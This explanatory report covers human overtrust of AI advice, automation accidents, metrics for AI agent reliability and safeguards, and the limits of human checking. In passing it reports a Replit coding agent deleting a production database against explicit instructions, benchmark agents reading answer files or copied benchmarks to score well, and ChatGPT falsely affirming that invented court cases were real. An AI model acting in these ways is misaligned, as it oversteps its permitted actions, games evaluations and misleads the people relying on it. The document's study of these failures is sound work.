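Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped answering "I don't know". When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right in total, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone.

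### Trusting too little

Physicians sometimes benefit very little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model and left the others with conventional resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may not have known what to ask, but access to such an accurate tool should have raised their scores by more than two points.

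Both this result and the one from Pakistan could be explained by what Lee and See call poor resolution, which means that people's reliance barely changes with the quality of the advice. A doctor can then ignore the model when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. The two results would be hard to explain if people simply trusted AI too much or too little.

Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance also varies with what people know about AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is that beginners are averse to AI, people who know a little are overconfident, and well-informed people are more balanced. However, they counted changes towards both right and wrong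 answers, so the fall to 16% could partly reflect stubbornness.

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports far more undertrust than overtrust. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and followed wrong advice in 3.9%. For members of the public of similar age and education, the figures were 45.1% and 9.0%.

The figures for rejected advice are probably much too high. According to the paper, they count only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals roughly match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. If all those trials were counted, people who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed would be recorded as rejecting good advice. The overtrust figures are probably too low, because their denominator includes trials in which the advice was correct. In trials with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model estimates that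 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's changed to match it.

### Training, incentives and answering first

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias, but the evidence that such training works is weak. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, so the trial shows that this amount doesn't eliminate automation bias in physicians, but not whether it reduces it. West Point cadets, who study AI as part of their education, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But they were also much better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds, and they did the experiment three years after the public did. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though they acknowledge they can't prove training caused it.

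The evidence is better for having people form their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw the suggestion first deferred to it more. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw the model's explanation first. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier work in which asking people to decide before seeing a recommendation reduced overreliance.

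Explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A note naming the matching purchase order would be useful to the invoice clerk if one click opened that order. A reassuring paragraph about the supplier might do more harm than good.

Answering before seeing advice is not enough to prevent overtrust. Everyone in the aircraft experiments and in those by Jones and colleagues gave an answer before receiving advice. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a one-line hint from the AI still changed 17% of the final answers, and a conversation changed 42%. Answering first may give some protection against a bare suggestion, but a persuasive model can argue against the person's answer.

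When participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* were paid for accuracy, they relied on the AI less, overrode it more often, and regained some of their willingness to suspend judgment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors of commission. Companies that pay reviewers per item approved therefore give them the wrong incentive.

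### Accidents

Experiments usually last about an hour, while people may use a real system for years. Accidents show what can happen over that time, but they are poor evidence of how common overtrust is, because nobody investigates the trips that inattentive drivers complete safely.

Tesla's Autopilot is the clearest case that Kahn and colleagues collect. In the first fatal US crash, the driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It also concluded that Autopilot's design did too little to keep drivers engaged. Courts have had to decide how to divide the blame. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and other controls. Four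 months later, the regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate.

The aviation cases are weaker evidence of overtrust. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the plane amid many warnings. The pilots weren't trusting a faulty autopilot, although years of relying on a good one may have weakened their skills. New software caused two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people, but Boeing had not explained it well to pilots, who could hardly have overtrusted a system they knew so little about.

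The Patriot missile system, which the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles, is a stronger case of overtrust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and training consisted largely of rote drills. Kahn and colleagues argue that operators learned to trust the system without question. In some of the incidents, the system was not in its fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target.

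Jeffrey Ding offers a rival explanation in *Machine Failing* (winter 2024–25), tracing such accidents to the way the military buys software. Officials set the requirements at the start, contractors build the system, and its operators get to try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Patriot's difficulty in telling friend from foe had already shown up in training exercises, but nobody fixed it properly. An Army project to study the operators' vigilance after the 2003 deaths ended with a warning against blaming them too much. The crew that shot down a Royal Air Force jet had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry.

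Ding's explanation also covers an accident that overtrust cannot explain. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Years earlier, the engineer Matt Jaffe had urged the contractor to add an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitude readings from different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle.

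Both explanations can be true of the Patriot case. Bad software explains why the screen showed an enemy, and habit helps explain why nobody questioned it. But even an operator with well-calibrated trust might have fired, given a minute to decide and no better source of information.

The cause of a 2026 strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, remains contested. The strike happened during the US-Israeli war on Iran, in which the American military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September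 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

Not all the causes that officials have named for the strike would be evidence of overtrust. If an officer approved the target from an outdated database and had nothing to contradict it, the problem was bad data. Ignoring a warning because the system still listed the target would be automation bias. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the strike can't count as a confirmed example of either.

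### The size and reach of the effect

How often people followed wrong advice varied widely in these experiments. At the low end, cadets followed it in under 10% of their answers. At the high end, about 90% of students followed it after discussing an uncertain question with a persuasive model. An average across such different situations would mean little. The effect is large when people are unsure, the AI argues for its answer and nobody tells them the right one. These conditions are common when people consult chatbots.

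The effect is also general, appearing among physicians, students, future army officers and the wider public. Expertise weakens it but does not remove it. It remains uncertain how often the effect does damage in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would do when it was wrong.

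The damage depends on how often the system errs and how many of its errors people accept. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases and people accept 40% of its errors, 0.8% of decisions go wrong because of it. Halving the model's error rate would halve the damage if people stayed equally alert. But they may become less alert, since a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Acceptance would have to double to 80% to cancel the improvement completely, so a more reliable model will usually still reduce the damage, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces errors.

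## How is the reliability of AI agents measured and engineered?

Overtrust does damage only when the system is wrong, so engineers can limit the damage by making systems fail less often, less badly or more predictably. Developers usually report an agent's accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes correctly. This measures how often the agent fails, but not how badly or how predictably.

Two agents can both score 60% on a hundred tasks and still differ in reliability. Agent A solves the same 60 tasks every time and always fails the other 40, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on any given run. If a company runs every task five times, A solves 60 tasks on all five runs, and B solves only about eight (0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%). The company can give A the tasks it handles well and leave the rest to people, but with B, nobody knows beforehand which results to check. B is more useful only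 to someone who can run a task several times and recognise a correct result, since it will solve about 99 of the tasks at least once in five runs.

Accuracy also counts a trivial failure the same as a disastrous one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to. A benchmark could count that deletion and a misnamed folder equally, as one failed task each.

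### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance that a system will work without failing for a set time under a set range of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents. People disagree about what counts as a failure when, for example, an agent issues the right refund but skips the identity check. Agents also encounter requests and websites that nobody listed in advance, and the software around them keeps changing.

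The study therefore measures four dimensions of behaviour that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when they change. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence shows when the agent is likely to fail. Safety, used here in a narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks operational rules and how much harm results.

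The table lists the twelve metrics and, for each, the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Types of action | The agent takes the same kinds of action each time | 0.77–0.90 |
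| | Order of actions | It takes them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Its costs and running time vary little | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy holds up when users reword a request | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
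| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Confidence is high on successes and low on failures | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent rarely breaks a rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | Its violations are mild | 0.39–0.88 |

For outcome consistency, suppose an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task. The variance of its results is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of ¼ when *p* is one half. The score for the task is

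1 − *p*(1 − *p*) / ¼ = (2*p* − 1)²

and the metric averages this over all tasks. Five successes in five attempts give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent.

An earlier version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so the consistency figures in the February 2026 preprint were too low. The corrected formula gives scores that are slightly too high. With only five attempts per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

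The researchers calculate each robustness metric by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75.

The calibration score is 1 minus the weighted average gap between an agent's average stated confidence and its actual success rate, with tasks grouped by stated confidence. An agent that always claims 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time scores 0.65. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities and is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

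For safety, the study defines risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity:

risk = (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging three of their four dimensions. They leave out the fourth, safety, because averaging could hide rare but severe failures.

### The tests and their results

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested each model as an agent on two benchmarks. The first was a subset of GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, with 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had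 found errors in the rest. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys required agents to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbade them to cancel.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other runs, the researchers changed date formats and field names, or injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agent's tool calls. They asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, and had GPT-4o search the transcripts for rule violations.

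Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid progress in capability. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Progress also varied by metric. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some recent models. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54 on discrimination, barely better than guessing. If an invoice agent scored this low, it would give the clerk who approves its payments almost no help in choosing which ones to check.

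Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied their order, which matters if, for example, an agent is interrupted after charging a card but before checking the stock. Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation in the airline tests was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to pay invoices.

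Most agents scored close to 1 on faults, but the fault test was mild. According to the study's pseudocode, the software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent faced a lasting fault in only about 2% of its calls.

The tracker has no models from late 2026, but newer models show the same inconsistency on another benchmark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on engineering tasks in unfamiliar software, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and on all five runs for nine of them. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, but it still earned full credit on all five runs for only 15 of the 36 tasks it solved at least once.

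Claude Fable 5.1's results on the same task varied more between runs than any other model's, but its total benchmark score varied the least because its good and bad results cancelled out across tasks. A company that looked only at the total would have wrongly concluded that it was the most dependable model.

### Reasons to doubt the gap

In *New Paper*, their essay on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons they could be wrong. The first is that choosing dimensions and metrics involves subjective judgment. They tried to limit this by borrowing from established engineering fields and finalizing the list of metrics before running the experiments.

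They also concede that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. If an agent is right 99% of the time, perhaps people can tolerate unpredictable failures in the other 1%. But they argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they don't expect agents based on language models to get there. For a company that pays 300 invoices a week, 99% accuracy means about 156 wrong payments a year, 99.9% means about 16, and 99.999% means about one every six years.

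Reliability could be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their first results continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They doubt it will, because they expect raising reliability from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

That expectation also affects how far reliability seems to lag behind accuracy. Between the lowest and highest scores on the tracker, reliability rises by 18 points and accuracy by 63. But if each tenfold reduction in failures is equally hard, it makes more sense to compare the factors by which the shortfalls shrink. Unreliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4, while the rate of failed tasks falls from 83.3% to 20%, a factor of 4.2. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by much less than it does in raw points.

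The study also separates reliability from capability less cleanly than intended. The six most reliable agents on the tracker are also the six most accurate, partly because the tracker uses the Brier score as its overall predictability score. An agent that always claims to be 100% certain gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score rises as it gets more tasks right, even if its confidence remains useless. Discrimination is better evidence for the study's thesis because overconfident agents can't raise it just by succeeding more often.

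The study is also limited because it covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety.

The Princeton team had to repair the GAIA tests as well. In the original setup, agents could open a file containing the answers, and they often went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answer every time will seem accurate and consistent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

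### Long tasks

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. In the earlier example of 100 independent steps, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes without an error 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable does so 90% of the time. More generally, if an agent has a small error rate *q* per step, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is about *e*^(−*qn*), where *qn* is the expected number of errors. To complete a thousand-step task without an error 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

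An agent that usually succeeds at long tasks may be highly reliable only at much shorter ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) charts agents' progress by the length of task they can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long human professionals take. If an agent reaches 80% on eight-hour tasks and its risk of failure is the same for every minute of task length, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 22 minutes.

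*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) finds that the reliability of leading models is still uneven, even on elementary prompts, and notes that a simple mistake can make everything that follows fail.

Real errors are rarely independent, which can make the simple formula too pessimistic. If all of an agent's errors come from a few invoices with strange layouts, it may process every other invoice perfectly. But an early error can also cause later ones. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, long conversations made its replies hostile and erratic, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

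Fixing errors as they occur makes an agent much more reliable. If a check fixes nine out of ten errors at each step, an agent with a 1% error rate per step performs like one with a 0.1% error rate, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Adding such a check may be much easier than making the model ten times more accurate.

### Safeguards

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts established engineering methods to AI. Like the Princeton study, it treats risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. Some safeguards reduce the probability, but many of the most useful ones limit the damage when the agent does fail.

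Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. An agent that prepares payments has to read purchase orders but doesn't need permission to edit them. Without that permission, it can't change an order to match an inflated invoice. The Replit agent evidently could delete the database, and its instructions did not stop it. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing limits through a separate program that the agent can't disable or alter, which checks each action before it takes effect. They also recommend specifying an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account.

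A fail-safe puts the system into a safe state when something goes wrong. For the invoice agent, this usually means holding the payment. If the agent can't find a delivery record, it should stop and ask. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour even though the agent hasn't completed its task. This approach is harder to apply where stopping is dangerous, as with a car on a motorway.

A circuit breaker stops a process automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. The company could block all payments if the agent tries to send more than €50,000 in an hour or pays the same supplier three times in a day. The breaker works without identifying the cause of the error. It will miss one duplicate payment of €8,400, but it will stop an agent that repeats the mistake on every invoice in the queue.

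Reversible actions give people time to correct an error that got through. The company could delay payments until the next morning, and a software team could keep backups that the agent has no permission to delete. Some actions, such as sending a confidential email, can't be undone, so controls have to catch any error before the agent acts.

Engineers should also test whether these safeguards work. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) borrows a method from Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey software deliberately causes failures to find weaknesses. In simulated tasks such as travel booking and customer support, success rates from a single run overestimated agents' reliability by 20–40%. Simpler agent designs did better under stress than complex ones.

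Test results go out of date when a company changes the model, its instructions or its tools. Pan and colleagues therefore want companies to retest whatever the change affects, record failures in use and calculate the failure rate. A company can't judge ten bad payments without knowing whether the agent made a thousand payments or a million. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the 479 times that self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. Cruise and Pony AI improved their rates per mile driven, but the data did not show a clear change for Waymo or Zoox. Companies could similarly count an agent's failures per tool call or per hour of work.

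### Redundancy

Redundancy means using several components to do a job that one could do alone, so that the system still works if one fails. Suppose each payment passes through three checks that each miss 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of the time.

Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an error that gets past one check is no more likely than any other error to get past the next. If 5% of errors are of a kind that none of the three checks can detect, such as a forged invoice that matches every record, each check may still miss 10% of errors overall, but together they miss slightly more than 5%. That is about 50 times the 0.1% that multiplication predicts.

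Checks that use the same AI model are especially likely to share blind spots. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. A person isn't necessarily an independent check either, because a clerk who sees two green ticks from earlier checks may look less carefully. If the agent were trying to get its errors past the checks, multiplying reliabilities would no longer be valid.

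Engineers can make checks more independent by giving them different information and methods. One program could search the bank's records for duplicate payments, another could compare quantities with the warehouse's delivery data, and the clerk could call the supplier about large amounts. Two more language models reading the same invoice would cost less to set up but probably add much less protection.

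Redundancy also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly stops 5% of correct payments, the company will delay about 14% of them. The clerk may then start to dismiss the warnings.

### Safe systems and reliable parts

Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at MIT, objects to treating safety as a matter of reliability. She argues that a system can be unsafe even if every component reliably works as specified, because accidents also result from interactions between components and from wrong requirements. Conversely, a safe system can include an unreliable component. An invoice agent that gives up on half its invoices is unreliable, but if it gives up without paying, those failures won't send money to the wrong place.

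The *Vincennes* disaster illustrates the first half of the argument. The ship's combat system had the right altitudes, but its display made the airliner's climb hard to see, so more accurate radar would not have helped. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case with AI, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No part seems to have failed when considered on its own.

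This is a serious objection to using an agent's benchmark scores as a measure of safety, even with all twelve metrics. The Princeton study tests an agent with its tools and a simulated customer, but not the company that uses the agent. In some agent hierarchies that Pan and colleagues discuss, authorisation violations increased as delegation chains grew longer, even when the agents completed more tasks, so a company that measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement.

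Reliability still matters under Leveson's argument, because a more reliable agent makes fewer wrong payments. But engineers need to start from the accidents they want to prevent and examine how the agent, the clerk, the records and the managers' incentives could combine to cause them. If managers pay the clerk per approval, that belongs in the safety analysis as much as the model's error rate does.

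Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, was more pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) summarises Perrow's theory and applies it to AI. Perrow described systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators don't expect and may not understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a replacement if a professor can't teach. A railway is tightly coupled, but its interactions are mostly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought that such a system would eventually have a major accident however carefully people ran it, and called these accidents "normal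 accidents".

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues thought AI was already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected several models. They expected coupling to increase. Agents that call tools, pass work to other agents and act without waiting for approval fit that prediction well.

Perrow's theory is a particular problem for redundancy, because every extra check is another part that can interact with the rest. Suppose a fraud detector freezes a supplier's account, and the invoice agent treats the freeze as a failed payment and retries through another account. The company then pays a supplier it was trying to block, even though both programs worked as designed. Simpler agents performed better in *ReliabilityBench*, which is modest support for keeping the number of parts small.

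Perrow's theory is less useful for deciding how much care is worthwhile, because it gives a reason to expect some accidents but no reason to think that engineers can't make them much rarer. Any system that can fail will fail if people run it for long enough, but it matters a great deal whether that takes a month or a thousand years. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, even though airliners are complex machines.

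It also suggests loosening the coupling, a remedy that does not depend on better models. Bianchi and colleagues propose a confirmation screen between a language model and a car's controls. Holding the invoice agent's large payments overnight would do something similar, provided someone examines them before morning and can recognise a wrong one.

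## Can people check AI output well enough?

Companies that use human verification pay people to catch errors in AI output. Whether this is worth paying for depends on how common errors are, how much harm they do, how long a proper check takes and how many errors the checker notices.

### The price of a caught error

Suppose the invoice agent prepares 1,000 payments and the clerk spends two minutes checking each. That takes about 33 hours, most of a working week. If the agent gets 1% of the payments wrong, the clerk will come across ten errors, or one every three hours and twenty minutes on average. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the clerk will come across only one error in the same 33 hours.

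At €30 an hour, each check costs €1. Checking pays for itself when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the error rate, *c* is the share of errors the clerk catches, *L* is the average loss when an error gets through, and *k* is the cost of one check. If the clerk catches 80% of errors and the agent makes them 1% of the time, checking is worthwhile as long as the average error costs more than €125. At an error rate of 0.1%, the threshold rises to €1,250. If the clerk also grows less attentive and catches only 40%, it rises to €2,500. A duplicate payment of €8,400 is above all three thresholds, but an honest supplier will usually return the money, so the real loss may be a few phone calls.

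A company that stops checking small payments as its agent improves may therefore be acting sensibly. But *L* is an average, and a company that has used the agent only briefly may never have seen the rare, ruinous error that would raise it.

Two minutes is also only enough for a shallow check. The clerk can compare the invoice with its order and glance at the payment history, but can't phone the supplier to ask whether its bank details have really changed. If a full check takes as long as doing the job by hand, the company saves nothing by using an agent, so it is always under pressure to make the check shallower.

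A company could save time by having the clerk check only doubtful payments. If the agent could pick out 100 payments that contained eight of the ten errors, the clerk could review them in little more than three hours. But the stated confidence of the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests was barely better than guessing, and 100 payments picked by an agent like that would contain little more than one error.

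### Why better tools can make worse checkers

There is good reason to expect the clerk's catch rate to fall as errors become rare, as the arithmetic so far allows. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered people who used to run an industrial process and now supervise the computer that runs it. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

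The clerk is a little better off than someone watching a dial, because each payment requires a click, but that may not help much. Plant managers tried to keep operators alert by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's answer to the vigilance problem was an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. The operator won't notice if everything has run well for a long time.

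Checking would still be difficult if people never got tired. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the computer is doing it properly. If the computer weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That description is about right for checking a model that recommends a treatment based on patterns no doctor knows, but it is too strong for checking invoices, because a clerk can look up whether the company has already paid.

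Checkers also need knowledge that they mostly get by doing the work. A clerk who processed invoices by hand for ten years may remember that one supplier's reminders look exactly like its invoices, but a successor who has only ever approved the agent's payments has had no chance to learn this. In 1983 Bainbridge reported some concern that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators so rarely get to practise.

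Rare errors also make it hard to measure how well the clerk is doing. With one error a week, it would take months to tell a clerk who catches 80% from one who catches 40%, and the company would need some other way to learn about the missed errors. The company could instead plant false invoices and count how many the clerk stops. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. This is less of a worry if the clerk knows that some errors are planted and learns afterwards which ones they were.

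### Endoscopists with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who are used to such a tool perform without it.

Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The study covers 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 procedures they did without it. The difference is six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

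The comparison was not randomized, and the doctors' workload and mix of patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many procedures as before. The detection rate on days with the AI suggests that these changes affected the results. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than the 28.4% they found before they had any AI, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline on the days without AI, but they call for randomized trials to confirm it.

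*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. For inexperienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

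Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone, which would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. But their experienced doctors had gained no measurable benefit from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it. The Norwegian result is also limited reassurance for an invoice clerk, who is expected to keep using the agent.

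### When the reviewer is the weaker partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second result contradicts the assumption, common among companies, that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone.

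How well people and AI did together depended on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When people classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision.

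Most of those systems predate chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review, and finds the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so the study itself depends on people checking AI output well enough.

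These averages suggest that human review is a poor way to improve accuracy, and that it gets worse as models get better. Suppose the agent makes one error in 1,000 payments, and the clerk has an 80% chance of stopping it but also stops 1% of the correct payments. The clerk will stop about eleven payments, ten of them correct. This is tolerable for invoices, because a wrongly held payment is delayed by a day, but a doctor who overruled ten correct diagnoses for every mistake caught would be doing harm.

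A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary cases may still be worth having if they stop a rare disastrous error, such as a payment that would bankrupt the company. The experiments were not designed to measure that benefit.

Some ways of combining people and AI may work better. In the 2026 update, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues can't say that the division of labour was the cause. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined diagnoses from doctors and AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups beat both the doctors and the models, because the two make different mistakes. This method differs from asking a doctor to approve a model's answer, and it takes more work because someone has to diagnose each case from scratch.

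### Court citations and code

People sometimes fail to check AI output properly even when checking is easy. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Looking up a decision in a legal database takes a minute or two, but one of the lawyers had instead asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined them $5,000.

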